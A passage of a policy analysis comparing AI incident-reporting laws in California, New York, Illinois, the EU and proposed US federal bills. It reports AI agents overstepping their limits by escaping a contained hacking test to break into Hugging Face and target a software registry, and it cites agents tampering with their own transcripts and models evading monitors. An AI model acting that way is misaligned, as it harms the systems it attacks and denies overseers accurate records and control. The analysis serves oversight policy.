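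Snow also spoke 16 days before METR published its finding that some agents had tampered with their own transcripts. Cal OES was therefore judging whether the agents had deceived OpenAI without some of the best evidence on the question. Its answer might well have been the same, since a little tampering doesn't make a billion-dollar disaster much more likely. But Cal OES had little information to work with, and it had no report to read because, under the law, the company initially decides whether it owes one.

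Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the committee, said at the hearing that it was "unclear to date if anyone is actually complying with SB 53". She also said it was no secret that none of the frontier companies met the law's thresholds when it passed. If so, legislators knew the reporting system they were creating might receive no reports for some time.

Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote SB 53, told Mission Local that his earlier bill, SB 1047, would have covered the breach. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed that bill in 2024. Wiener was running for Congress at the time of his comments and has an obvious interest in being proved right, but SB 1047 would have imposed broader duties, including yearly outside audits. Newsom's office replied that SB 53 was designed to adapt as threats change. OpenAI, whose leaders had opposed SB 1047, has since asked the state to strengthen SB 53, The Next Web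 reports in *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*.

OpenAI connected its agents to the break-in on 20 July, so if the breach had qualified, its report would have been due by 4 August, two weeks after it told the public. The four required items would have added little to OpenAI's blog post, so the public and the state would have learned little more from a lower threshold alone. GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, a policy brief from September, recommends covering near misses and incidents during training, testing and internal use. It also recommends independent investigations of the serious ones, rules on which data developers must preserve, and a trial of legal protection for companies that report early and candidly. The investigations would probably have helped most here, because METR and Redwood could examine only what OpenAI allowed.

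California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, has announced his own investigation of the breach. The state may therefore learn more from his investigation than from the office it chose to receive incident reports.

### New York's financial regulator

New York first passed a broader law. According to JD Supra, the original RAISE Act required developers to disclose known or suspected critical harm and any increased risk of it, including risk from a model's autonomous behaviour or from failures of control. Developers would have had to report to the attorney general and the state's homeland security and emergency division within 72 hours. *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026) reports that Governor Kathy Hochul signed an amendment on 27 March 2026 that brought key definitions closer to California's.

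The amendment also postponed the law, which would originally have taken effect 90 days after its enactment in 2025, by the end of March 2026 at the latest. Without the amendment, OpenAI might have owed New York a report about Hugging Face in July. Under the final text, any duty to report would depend on the same fourth branch as in California, and it is doubtful that this branch applies.

The final text, the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), requires a developer to report a critical safety incident within 72 hours of determining that one has occurred, or of learning enough to reasonably believe so. The second trigger makes it harder for a company to wait until it has finished investigating, as OpenAI did with the Medicare portal. Reports go to the Office of Digital Innovation, Governance, Integrity and Trust (DIGIT), which is part of the Department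 of Financial Services, the state's supervisor of banks and insurers.

DIGIT has more freedom than Cal OES to share what it receives. It may send both incident reports and internal-use summaries to other governmental entities, and it must consider sending them to the attorney general. California's officials must weigh the risks to trade secrets and security before sharing, while DIGIT may choose whether to do so. New York therefore avoids the problem of summaries that nobody else can read, but developers have less assurance about who will read them.

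Incident reports are exempt from the state's public-records law, both while DIGIT holds them and after it passes them on. The exemption for internal-use assessments is less clear, because it refers to assessments under section 1421 of the act, while the duty to send DIGIT summaries of them is in section 1422. This is probably a drafting error, and a court might well overlook it, but anyone who requests the summaries could argue that they are public.

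The act treats trade secrets differently in documents that a developer publishes, such as its safety framework. The developer may redact anything necessary to protect its trade secrets, its cybersecurity, public safety or national security. It must describe what it removed and why, as far as it can without giving the secret away, and keep the full version for five years. According to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*, the original act would have let the attorney general read the unredacted safety protocol. The final act includes no such right, although DIGIT may write rules requiring developers to send it their frameworks.

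New York doesn't limit how the reports may be used either. The attorney general can seek up to $1 million for a large developer's first violation and up to $3 million for each later one. The act gives private parties no new right to sue, but it preserves their existing rights, so a plaintiff suing on other grounds could try to obtain the report.

### Getting the New York office ready

Hochul announced DIGIT's first full-time employee on 21 September, a little over three months before the reports could start to arrive. He is deputy director Marc Gilman, a technology lawyer and former head of compliance at an AI security company (Spangler, 2026, *NYS' new AI oversight office gets first full-time hire, Gov. Hochul announces*). The state planned to begin registering developers in November and enforcing the law in January.

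WRFA's *AI Developers Required To Register With NYS, Follow Strict Guidelines* reports that staff at New York's financial services department with experience in cybersecurity and AI were already working on the law, with help from the state's technology and homeland security agencies, and that more full-time staff would follow. Finance.ua's *Нью-Йорк посилює контроль за ШІ* puts the state's budget for the work at $10.4 million. That is more than three times the yearly cost of NASA's contract for processing aviation reports, though the state's budget also pays for new computer systems and enforcement. The act lets the department recover its costs from large developers.

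In October, Matias and Zhang (2026) published *Incident Reporting Beyond Frontier Models*, a memo on what the new system will miss. They argue that a threshold based on training compute fits agents badly, because an agent's danger depends on how independently it works, where a company deploys it and which tools it can use. They cite an experiment in which University of Toronto researchers showed that publicly available models, running on local machines, could power a computer worm that adapts as it spreads. The original developer of such a model may never see what people do with it, so Matias and Zhang want reports from the whole supply chain.

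New York lets the public report suspected incidents, but its act applies only to frontier models, so it would not cover a worm built on a smaller model, however much harm the worm did. Requiring every business that deploys agents to report incidents would fix this and would give a custodian enough reporters to make anonymity realistic. But it would also increase the number of reports, and CISA is already struggling with the volume it receives. Small businesses, moreover, might not know what their agents did or why.

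In the memo, Matias and Zhang also discuss whether DIGIT can trust the information it receives. There are no agreed standards for reporting or analysing AI incidents, and they say that some training methods give models an incentive to mislead testers and investigators. They add that the act gives some companies a reason not to report, and propose reducing the burden of filing and setting strict rules on conflicts of interest. A lighter burden would help small reporters most, since a frontier developer that files nothing is more likely to be deterred by its lawyers' advice than by the work of filing.

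Without new legislation, DIGIT can write rules that require further information, including about what a developer learned after an incident. Whether it could require reports of near misses is less clear, because the legislature defined which incidents developers must report.

### Illinois sends a copy to the enforcer

In Illinois, developers must report a critical safety incident within 72 hours to the attorney general and to the Illinois Emergency Management Agency and Office of Homeland Security, as Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) explains. The emergency agency also receives quarterly summaries of risk from internal use. According to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026), the agency administers the law in consultation with the attorney general.

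A developer in Illinois therefore can't expect the custodian to withhold a report from the people who might sue over it. The attorney general at least doesn't have to wait for another office to recognise a report as evidence of a violation.

SB 315 also requires the outside audit that California dropped. From 1 January 2028, large developers must hire an independent auditor every year, according to Greenberg Traurig's *Illinois Enacts Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*. The developer then has 30 days to publish the audit report, without its trade secrets and sensitive security details, and send it to the two state offices. McDermott's *Illinois advances frontier AI transparency and audit requirements* notes that the state's copy is also redacted. The developer keeps the full version for as long as it deploys the model, plus five years. State officials therefore receive the same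 text as the public, and have to find another way to get the rest if they suspect that the redactions hide something.

| | California | New York | Illinois |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who receives incident reports? | Office of Emergency Services | DIGIT, in the Department of Financial Services | Emergency agency and attorney general |
| Usual deadline | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Does the attorney general get a copy? | If officials pass it on | DIGIT must consider it | Yes, from the developer |
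| First yearly report on incidents | 1 January 2027 | 1 January 2028 | 1 January 2029 |
| Status in December 2026 | In force | Takes effect 1 January 2027 | Not yet in force |

The date for Illinois's first yearly report comes from a summary by Carahsoft, a technology vendor. Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* lists 1 January 2028 as the start date for the duty to publish a safety framework, the same day as the audits.

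### An emergency office or a financial regulator?

An emergency office works around the clock and knows how to alert hospitals, police and utilities, which would be valuable if a model helped someone release a pathogen. But it normally learns of a disaster from its effects, and most of what a frontier developer could usefully report hasn't caused any harm yet. The office needs people who understand the models to read summaries of internal testing and notice, for example, that a model has started to evade its monitors. Cal OES can draw on the state's cybersecurity centre, but LawAI thinks Cal OES and the attorney general both still need specialists.

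Cal OES also has little power to act on the reports it reads. LawAI finds that it has no clear authority to make a company change its behaviour, and the attorney general has no clear mandate to step in unless someone has broken the law. Arnold and Llerena have a similar concern about Illinois, where valuable information could be held by an agency with limited authority. A state would then bear most of the burden of reporting and get few of the benefits.

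The Department of Financial Services seems a better fit, even though banking has little to do with AI, because its staff are used to supervising large companies and reading documents those companies would rather keep private. DIGIT can write rules, charge developers for its costs and ask for more information after an incident. It isn't a powerful regulator yet, because its own penalty for failing to register is only $1,000 a day and it depends on the attorney general for larger penalties. Its effectiveness will depend largely on whether it can recruit people with the right technical knowledge on a state salary, when the companies it oversees want to hire the same people.

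The drawback is that DIGIT both keeps the reports and administers the rules, with no promise about how it will use what it reads. The FAA was in roughly the same position before it handed its reports to NASA. This dual role matters less here than it did for pilots, because developers have a legal duty to report, but it could still discourage them from writing more than the short statement the act requires.

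Secure storage gets little attention in these laws. California's reporting section and New York's act require officials to protect the internal-use reports from unauthorised access, but neither sets a technical standard, a date for deleting old reports or a deadline for warning developers after a break-in. All three requirements would have helped the chemical companies whose files CISA held.

Once all three laws are in force, a developer with a reportable incident will have to report it to four offices. California and New York both let their offices accept a federal report instead, if the federal government creates a suitable reporting requirement and doesn't override the state laws. A developer that chose this option in California would no longer have to report to Cal OES, but New York would still require a copy of the federal report.

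## The European AI Office and its duty of professional secrecy

A developer that must report to four offices in three American states may also have to report to one in Brussels. Under the European Union's *Artificial Intelligence Act* (2024), the AI Office, part of the European Commission, receives incident reports about the most capable general-purpose models. The Commission can also fine the developers of those models. The FAA likewise both collected reports and imposed penalties until it handed the collection of reports to NASA. The EU has kept both jobs within the Commission and relies mainly on a duty of secrecy to protect the reports.

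### Who receives which report

Article 55 of the Act applies to providers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk", meaning models capable enough to cause harm on a large scale. These providers must report serious incidents to the AI Office without undue delay, along with possible corrective measures. They must also report to national authorities "as appropriate", a phrase the Act doesn't define.

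Article 73 covers high-risk AI systems, such as those that screen job applicants or control critical infrastructure. Their providers report incidents to a market surveillance authority, the national body that enforces product rules, in the country where the incident happened. That authority must immediately notify the Commission. The provider must investigate the incident, and until it has informed the authorities, it may not alter the system in a way that could hide the causes.

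The European Union created a third reporting route in July 2026, in a set of amendments called the Digital Omnibus. It applies when the same company or corporate group develops both a high-risk system and the general-purpose model it is built on. With some exceptions, these companies report to the AI Office, so a developer that sells its system across Europe doesn't have to deal with a different authority in each country.

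| | Article 55 | Article 73 | Article 75(1a) |
|---|---|---|---|
| What does it cover? | General-purpose models with systemic risk | High-risk systems | High-risk systems built on the provider's own model |
| Who receives the report? | AI Office and, as appropriate, national authorities | National market surveillance authority | AI Office |
| Who must the recipient tell? | Nobody specified | The Commission | The authority in the provider's home country |

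Article 55 matters most for now. Pustozerova and colleagues explain that Article 73 has applied since August 2026, but the Digital Omnibus postponed the main requirements for high-risk systems to December 2027 or August 2028, depending on the type of system. The postponed rules include those that define which systems are high-risk, so Article 73 probably has very little to apply to yet.

The Act defines a serious incident as one that directly or indirectly leads to any of these:

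- death or serious harm to someone's health
- serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure
- a breach of EU laws that protect fundamental rights
- serious harm to property or the environment

The American state laws have no equivalent of the branch on fundamental rights. Data protection is a fundamental right in the EU, so the hypothetical case of the stolen passwords might well be reportable there, though probably not in California.

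### The Code of Practice

The Act sets no fixed number of days for reports under Article 55. The deadlines come from Commitment 9 of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which developers can sign as a way of showing that they comply with the Act. OpenAI has signed the whole Code, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki*. A developer that doesn't sign still has to report, but without these deadlines:

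| What the model's involvement led to | Initial report due within |
|---|---|
| Serious disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| Serious cybersecurity breach | 5 days |
| Death | 10 days |
| Serious harm to health, fundamental rights, property or the environment | 15 days |

The period starts when the developer learns of its model's involvement. The developer must then send updates every four weeks until it has resolved the incident, and a final report within 60 days after that. A slow repair therefore delays the full explanation, though the updates keep the AI Office informed in the meantime.

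According to the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that grades AI companies on safety, the reports must cover the timeline, the harm and who suffered it, the chain of events and the model's part in it, the corrective actions and an analysis of the root cause. Developers must keep the documentation for at least five years. They must also check press reports, research and incident databases for incidents they missed, and give users and other outsiders a clear way to report incidents.

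This is much more than the short statement California requires. In the invented case, a proper root cause analysis would have to mention the postponed repair, so the developer would admit it to an office that can seek a fine.

### Article 78 step by step

The EU's treaties forbid its officials to disclose information covered by professional secrecy, even after they leave their jobs. Article 78 of the Act adds specific rules, which also apply to reports under Article 55:

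1. The duty binds the Commission, market surveillance authorities, the bodies that certify high-risk systems, and anyone else involved in applying the Act.
2. They must protect trade secrets and other confidential business information, including source code. They must also protect investigations, public and national security, legal proceedings and classified information.
3. Authorities may request only the data that they strictly need to assess risks and use their powers.
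4. They must protect the data with adequate cybersecurity measures and delete it when they no longer need it.
5. National authorities and the Commission may exchange confidential information. Extra restrictions apply to certain systems used by police, border and asylum authorities.
6. The Commission and EU countries may also send confidential information to foreign regulators where necessary, but only under an arrangement that guarantees adequate confidentiality.

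The duty of secrecy doesn't stop authorities from exchanging information or issuing warnings, so in the invented case the AI Office could warn the three other companies that use the faulty software. Nor does it override a duty to provide information under national criminal law. Trade secrets are also not protected where EU trade secret law allows disclosure, for example to reveal wrongdoing in the public interest.

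The duty to delete data is an advantage over the American state laws, but "adequate" is a vague standard for protecting such sensitive files. Article 78 also sets no deadline for telling a developer that someone has broken into its file.

Article 78's biggest omission is that it does not stop the AI Office from using a report against the company that sent it, even to support a fine. The Commission can fine a provider of a general-purpose model up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. EU aviation rules give pilots much more protection.

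Under the Digital Omnibus, information that the AI Office collects through its new powers over AI systems may be used "only for the purpose of this Regulation". This limit doesn't cover reports about models under Article 55. It may stop a different regulator from using the information, but the AI Office can still use it to enforce the Act, since enforcement is one of the Act's purposes. Developers are likely to worry mainly about the AI Office.

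Article 78 doesn't protect the developer's own documents from disclosure in a lawsuit. New EU product liability rules cover software and let courts order a company to disclose relevant evidence, with safeguards for trade secrets. They apply to products sold after 9 December 2026.

### Could a journalist obtain a report?

A separate law, Regulation 1049/2001, lets EU citizens and residents request documents from the Commission, including documents that companies sent to it. The Commission must refuse if disclosure would undermine certain interests, which fall into two groups:

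- **No balancing:** public security, defence, international relations, economic policy and personal privacy.
- **Balancing:** commercial interests, court proceedings, legal advice, and the purpose of inspections, investigations and audits. The Commission must release the document anyway if there is an overriding public interest. A similar rule protects its internal decision-making, but only against serious harm.

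If only part of a document is sensitive, the Commission must release the rest. If the Commission refuses a request, the applicant can ask it to reconsider and then go to the EU's General Court or complain to the European Ombudsman.

In the invented case, the Commission could withhold the description of the attack on security grounds while other companies still had the flaw. It would normally remove the engineer's and manager's names to protect their privacy. The postponed repair is harder to withhold as a commercial secret, because the developer would have to explain how disclosure would damage its business. The drug company PTC Therapeutics failed to do this in 2020, when the EU's Court of Justice upheld a decision by the European Medicines Agency to release most of a clinical study report. In the US, by contrast, the Supreme Court dropped the requirement to show substantial competitive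 harm in 2019.

The exception for investigations may matter more in practice. For merger and cartel files, the EU's courts let the Commission presume that disclosure would do harm, without examining each document. It isn't clear whether they would allow the same presumption for an AI Office investigation, but Article 78 expressly protects investigations, which would help the Commission's case. If they did, an applicant would have to identify an overriding public interest, and a general appeal to transparency would probably not be enough. The applicant's chances should improve once the AI Office has closed its investigation.

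A national authority that receives a report under Article 73 will apply its own country's public-records law, so the public could have better access to a report in one country than in another.

The public may also learn something from enforcement. For AI systems it supervises, the AI Office must publish its decisions on breaches and binding commitments, including the names of the companies and any penalties. It doesn't have to publish the incident reports, and the Act doesn't require a yearly summary of them, as California's law does.

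### What outside experts may see

The Act created a scientific panel of independent experts to advise the AI Office. Its members have no automatic right to read incident reports. If they suspect that a model poses a concrete risk in the EU, they can send the AI Office a formal alert. To get information from the developer, they have to ask the Commission, which may request it if the information is necessary and proportionate for the panel's work.

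The AI Office can also evaluate a model to investigate systemic risks, or when the developer's answers are not enough to judge whether the developer complied. The Commission may appoint outside experts for this, including members of the panel, and can request access to the model and its source code. The experts must be independent of AI providers, and the duty of secrecy also applies to them.

This would fix several problems that METR and Redwood had at OpenAI. The Commission would choose the investigators and the questions, and the investigators could ask to run the main model involved. Experts working for the Commission would probably see more than METR did but be able to tell the public less.

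### OpenAI's notice and the incidents it did not report

Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier confirmed on 23 July that OpenAI had notified the Commission of the Hugging Face breach, but he gave no details of the exchange (Swissinfo, *Bruselas dice que tiene «buena colaboración» con OpenAI tras su incidente cibernético*). Commission officials later said that OpenAI and Anthropic had each told them about their incidents before these became public (The Indian Express, *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks*). If the officials are right, OpenAI informed the Commission within about a day of connecting its agents to the breach, well within the Code's five-day limit.

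OpenAI did less about another incident, which involved RubyGems, an online software registry. Independent security researchers reported in September that OpenAI's agents had targeted the registry in May, partly by trying to exploit a newly discovered flaw. A Commission spokesman told Euractiv that the AI Office knew about the incident and was in contact with OpenAI, but had received no formal report (*OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité*). OpenAI said that its agents had used the registry for harmless tasks and to retrieve public information, and that it couldn't confirm the attempts to exploit a flaw.

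In a third case, OpenAI's agents turned a German-language website into a message board. Euractiv wrote in September that OpenAI had not reported this either, but The Next Web says the Commission has confirmed a report. Both could be right if OpenAI filed it late. It is unclear which duty the report was meant to satisfy, since nobody has shown that the agents stole anything or caused measurable harm.

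Euractiv suggests that OpenAI may be interpreting the duty to report narrowly. That is plausible, but if OpenAI's account of RubyGems is accurate, there was probably no serious incident to report. Like California's emergency office, the AI Office can't easily judge this without a report, but it has the power to demand answers.

### The Commission asks for more

The Commission began using that power in the autumn. On 9 October, Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for technology, told the scientific panel that the first requests for information had gone to providers of the most advanced models around the world. Five days later, she said the requests covered security, external evaluation and how companies monitor the use of their models.

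Virkkunen did not name the companies. Euronews reported that OpenAI and Anthropic had received requests after the AI Office judged the documents they volunteered to be insufficient, according to *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026). The Commission can make either a simple request or a formal decision, and Hardwareluxx's *EU fordert Auskünfte von OpenAI und Anthropic* notes that the legal form of these requests is not public. When that article was published in October, the Commission had not found any breach of the Act.

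The AI Act might not apply to these incidents at all. It exempts models developed and put into service solely for scientific research, according to the law firm Osborne Clarke's marked-up copy of the amended Act, *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). It also exempts research, testing and development before a model goes on the market, except for tests in real-world conditions. MLex (2026) points out that it is unclear how this exemption applies when a model escapes from a test that was supposed to be contained.

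Lawyers who think the Act doesn't apply can point out that OpenAI never released the internal model chiefly responsible for the Hugging Face breach. But a Commission official thinks the Act can apply if an escaped model affects the EU market. Herbosch (2026) argues in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* that the breach was reportable, but warns that future incidents may not be.

The official's view makes practical sense, because Hugging Face suffered the same break-in whether or not the model was for sale. But the law is hard to read that way, because it ties most duties to placing a model on the market. The argument for a duty to report is stronger in OpenAI's case than in most, because GPT-5.6 Sol, which it has released, was also involved. If only the internal model had been involved, a developer could have argued that any notice it sent was voluntary. Lawmakers could settle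 the question by explicitly covering testing and internal use, as GovAI recommends.

### Investigations and shared lessons

GovAI criticises the EU's rules for not requiring independent investigations of serious incidents or routine sharing of the lessons with other developers. It wants authorities to check that developers have fixed their failures. It also wants more reliable ways of tracing an agent to whoever is responsible for it, which would help when the affected organisation discovers an incident first.

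The Commission can appoint experts, demand documents and issue warnings, so a defender of the Act could argue that it already has the powers it needs. It has also followed up on the summer's incidents rather than just filing OpenAI's notice. The argument is reasonable for investigations, but it depends on the Commission choosing to act and having enough qualified staff. The Digital Omnibus promises the AI Office adequate resources, subject to the EU's budget.

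The AI Office may warn other developers about an incident, but the Act doesn't require it to tell them the cause. Officials who are unsure whether a detail is confidential have an incentive to withhold it. Requiring the Office to publish an edited account after each investigation would give them a reason to settle whether the detail is confidential, even if readers could still guess which developer was involved.

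Investigators also need the evidence to have been kept. Pustozerova and colleagues note that the Act requires logs from high-risk systems to be kept for at least six months, which may be too short if an attacker compromises an agent gradually. The Act also doesn't specify that the logs must record an agent's tool use or changes to its memory.

Some incidents don't have a single cause that one company could report. Fernández Ashman, Anwar and Bieńkiewicz (2026), in *EU Regulations Are Not Ready for Multi-Agent AI Incidents*, object that the Commission's draft guidelines for Article 73 assume that one system fails on one occasion. Their example is pricing algorithms in Germany's fuel market, which reacted to each other and raised prices without explicit coordination. If agents from several companies caused harm together, each company might see only its own agent behaving normally and report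 nothing. The Commission will hear about incidents from both developers and national authorities, so it is well placed to connect such cases, but it can do so only if the guidelines tell companies to report interactions between systems.

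## Federal bills and the White House task force in the United States

US federal law has no equivalent of the EU's duty to report AI incidents. Two House bills would create one, and both would have the Department of Commerce hold the reports. The *FRONTIER Act* (2026) would let state attorneys general receive the reports and sue. The *AI Incident Reporting Act* (2026), by Texas Republican Nathaniel Moran, would keep the reports almost entirely out of court. Congress has passed neither bill, and in October the White House began setting up its own reporting channel.

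### What developers would have to report

The FRONTIER Act covers any developer that has trained, or started to train, a model with more than 10^26 operations. Its definition of a critical safety incident covers the same four categories as the state laws, but tampering with a model's weights, stealing them or losing control of a model would count even if nobody died or was injured. The Hugging Face breach, which California's emergency office considered below its threshold, could therefore qualify as a loss of control. But the bill doesn't define loss of control, and OpenAI might argue that it never lost control of agents it could still switch off.

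A developer would have 72 hours to report an incident after learning enough to reasonably believe that it has occurred. The report could be about as brief as the one California requires, giving the date, the reason the incident qualifies, and whether it involved internal use of the model. It would go to a new official, the Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security, who could require more detail by regulation. If an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer would have to alert a law enforcement agency within 24 hours. The drafting leaves some doubt about whether the Under Secretary would also get a report in these most serious cases.

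Moran's bill would have the Secretary of Commerce decide by regulation which models and developers it covers, rather than setting a computing threshold. Those developers would have seven days to report. They would have to report many more things, including a model's attempts to evade oversight or get into systems without permission, and evidence that it could help people build weapons or carry out major cyberattacks. They would also have to report near misses in which their safeguards played no part in preventing harm. Each report would have to give what the developer knows about the causes, the weaknesses involved and the safeguards that failed.

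Under this bill, Commerce might have received OpenAI's first warning much earlier. If the Secretary had designated the model, OpenAI would probably have had a week to report that an internal team had caught agents reaching the internet in late May. That deadline would have fallen more than a month before the break-in. The FRONTIER Act would have required OpenAI to report what the team saw only if it amounted to a loss of control, and OpenAI might well have decided that it didn't.

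### Who could read the reports

| | FRONTIER Act | AI Incident Reporting Act |
|---|---|---|
| Who holds the reports? | Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security | Secretary of Commerce |
| Who else may receive them? | State attorneys general who opt in | Other federal agencies, including intelligence and law enforcement |
| What does Congress get? | Anonymised yearly totals, from 2028 | Notice of individual reports, to ten leaders and committee chairs |
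| Is there a specific public-records exemption for incident reports? | No | Yes, from federal, state and local laws |
| Is there a limit on use against the developer? | No | Yes, with exceptions |
| What is the maximum penalty for a violation? | $1 million a day | $2 million a day |

The FRONTIER Act would require the Under Secretary to restrict incident reports to staff with a specific need to know. This is better than California's rule, which covers only reports about internal use. But any state's attorney general could opt in to receive the same reports, and the bill has no need-to-know rule for their offices. The Under Secretary could write rules on sending the copies securely, but dozens of offices might then have to store them. Attorneys general, who bring lawsuits, would gain access to reports that California's emergency office would lose.

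The bill's only public-records exemption covers assessments of the largest developers by "independent verification organisations", private bodies that the Under Secretary would license. It does not cover incident reports. If a journalist requested an incident report, Commerce would probably rely on Exemption 4, the general exemption for confidential business information. It would have a good case, because the bill promises developers a confidential way to report, and courts look for such assurances. Developers would have more reason to worry about the copies held by state attorneys general, which would come under their own states' public-records laws. The bill doesn't override those laws.

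Two of the bill's clauses conflict over whether the Under Secretary receives unredacted audit reports, which are more revealing. Large developers would have to hire an outside auditor every year to check whether they follow their own safety frameworks. Under section 4(c), the developer sends the Under Secretary a redacted copy of the audit report, and even a special request produces only a redacted copy. Under section 4(f), a developer that redacts something before publishing it must send the Under Secretary the unredacted version. This seems to cover audit reports, since developers have to publish them.

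Section 4(f) has no exception for audits, so the bill probably gives the full audit report to the Under Secretary but not to the attorneys general. A developer could argue that a specific rule about audits should override a general one about redactions. It could also argue that if Congress had meant officials to see unredacted audits, it would have said so expressly, as section 5 does for assessments by verification organisations. The sponsors could resolve this with one sentence. They should also decide whether the public may request the unredacted audits, because the exemption for assessments doesn't cover audits.

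Moran's bill is clearer than the FRONTIER Act about public records requests. Since 2009, any new law that exempts records from the Freedom of Information Act has had to cite a particular paragraph of that Act. Moran's bill cites the paragraph, but the FRONTIER Act's exemption for assessments does not, so a court might have to decide whether that exemption is valid.

Moran's bill names ten people in Congress: the Speaker, the Senate majority leader, both minority leaders and the chairs of six committees. A party that controls both chambers, as the Democrats will from January, holds eight of these posts. The Secretary would have 48 hours to tell the ten about a report of an imminent or ongoing danger. The deadline for other reports appears to be 30 days, but read literally, it applies only to follow-up reports, so Congress might not hear about some first reports at all. The bill doesn't require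 Commerce to publish anything, even yearly totals.

### The Hugging Face breach under both bills

Suppose both bills had been law in July and OpenAI had sent Commerce the same frank report under each, including the observation in late May and the advice on 27 June to let the hacking test continue. On 20 July, OpenAI linked its agents to the break-in, so the report would have been due by 23 July under the FRONTIER Act and by 27 July under Moran's bill.

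Under the FRONTIER Act, the Commerce Department could study the report for signs that OpenAI had broken the law, for example by not following its published safety framework. The US attorney general could sue over such a violation. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, could also sue if he had opted in, but a federal lawsuit over the same violation would put his on hold. Bonta could also use his copy of the report in his existing investigation of the breach, because the bill doesn't limit how he may use it. Hugging Face could ask the court for the report if it sued OpenAI.

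The Secretary of Commerce could also order a developer to stop using a model, but only if the model posed an imminent risk of catastrophe. The bill sets the same threshold of deaths, injuries and damage as California's law, and the Hugging Face breach fell far below it.

Under Moran's bill, Commerce could pass the report to the FBI and the intelligence agencies. They could use it to warn other companies or stop the AI agents, but not to build a case against OpenAI. Bonta would have no right to a copy. Hugging Face could not obtain the report, or any notes that OpenAI wrote solely to prepare it, but it could still demand the original messages from May and June. The members of Congress who heard about the report could hold a hearing. Commerce could use the report to penalise OpenAI for filing late, and could subpoena records to check whether OpenAI had left anything out.

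The protection seems to cover only the company that files the report. Prosecutors could apparently use the report against others, such as the manager who put off the repair in the invented case of the stolen passwords, or the maker of the faulty software. NASA's system protects individuals because they decide what to write. A company's report also depends on what its employees are willing to tell the lawyers who draft it, so protecting only the company could leave unprotected the people whose candour matters most.

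### Do use limits buy candour or shield misconduct?

Hoefer points out that incident reports become more sensitive as they become more useful. Supporters of use limits can argue that companies will write useful reports only if the law protects those reports, because penalties can't do much about what companies leave out. OpenAI's lawyers would have had little reason to mention the advice of 27 June in a document that California's attorney general could use in court. Under Moran's bill, companies would report the causes and the failed safeguards and receive protection in return. The FRONTIER Act offers no such protection, so developers would probably tell the Under Secretary as little as the regulations allowed.

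The opposing argument is that a company shouldn't be able to keep its own admissions out of court by sending them to Commerce. Defenders of the bill can reply that it protects only the report, since anyone may still prove the same facts with other evidence. This is a good answer for Hugging Face, which knew that someone had broken in, but it is less convincing for people who don't know that anything happened to them. Commerce would publish nothing, so some victims might never learn that there was evidence to ask for. The secrecy would shield misconduct more than the use limit would, and a short public notice of each serious incident would solve much of the problem.

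The protections in Moran's bill are also broader than those in other sectors. The bill has no exception for deliberate wrongdoing, whereas the FAA can use a pilot's report of a crime, Europe's aviation rules don't protect wilful misconduct, and the 2022 cyber reporting act lets officials use reports to prosecute crimes arising from an incident. Moran's bill would also protect a late report as fully as a prompt one, apart from the penalty for lateness. A pilot must file within 10 days to qualify for the FAA's waiver. Congress could add an exception for deliberate wrongdoing and a deadline to qualify for protection without removing the protection for honest mistakes.

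Developers might not trust the limit. It bars any government from using a report to regulate the company that sent it, except to prevent a risk to national security or public safety. A regulator could nearly always describe a restriction on a model as preventing such a risk. The limit therefore protects developers better from fines and lawsuits than from new restrictions, which a developer about to release a profitable model may fear more.

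The FRONTIER Act would rely less on the candour of the biggest companies, those with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years. After an incident, the Under Secretary could order a new assessment by a verification organisation, which would have access to the developer's unredacted records, staff and systems. The assessors could find the advice of 27 June even if OpenAI had not reported it. Their position would be much stronger than METR's at OpenAI, although the developer would still hire its own assessor. For smaller developers, the Under Secretary would depend mainly on the short incident reports and the yearly audits.

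### Employees who report incidents

The FRONTIER Act would also let any member of the public, including a developer's own employees, report incidents to Commerce confidentially, so an employee could disclose what the company left out. But it would not stop the developer from firing them for it. The sponsors' earlier draft, the Great American AI Act, contained whistleblower protections, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*. Leaving them out was a mistake if the aim is to learn about incidents, because confidentiality does little to reassure an engineer who could be identified as one of the few people who knew about the problem.

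A separate bill, the AI Whistleblower Protection Act, would fill this gap. Introduced by Senator Charles Grassley in May 2025, it would protect current and former employees who disclose AI security flaws, violations of the law or serious dangers to the public. Unlike California's law, it would also cover contractors. Legal 500's *Congress Weighs Federal AI Whistleblower Protections For Tech Industry Insiders* (2026) reports that Grassley tried to speed it through the Senate in late September. It was still pending in early November. Jay Obernolte, the Republican who introduced the FRONTIER Act, co-sponsors the whistleblower bill, so he may have seen no need to repeat its protections in his own bill. But if only the FRONTIER Act passed, employees would get a place to report and no new protection for doing so.

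### Would federal law replace the state laws?

The FRONTIER Act would bar states from imposing "new substantive obligations" on AI developers in three areas: disclosure of how they manage catastrophic risk, outside audits, and incident reporting. States could still enforce general laws and rules for businesses that use AI. The *Section-by-Section Summary* from the office of Rep. Lori Trahan, the bill's Democratic co-author, names SB 53, the RAISE Act and SB 315 as targets, although the word "new" could suggest that existing laws survive.

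The ban on state rules is wider than the federal reporting duty that would replace them. The ban covers any event during a model's development that bears on its potential to cause catastrophic harm, which would include many near misses. The FRONTIER Act doesn't require developers to report most near misses, and the ban would stop states from requiring it.

The Under Secretary would have 180 days to set up the federal reporting channel, but the ban on state rules has no delayed start date. So for up to six months, developers might have no duty to report to the states and no federal office ready to take their reports. Congress could avoid this gap by delaying the ban until the channel opens.

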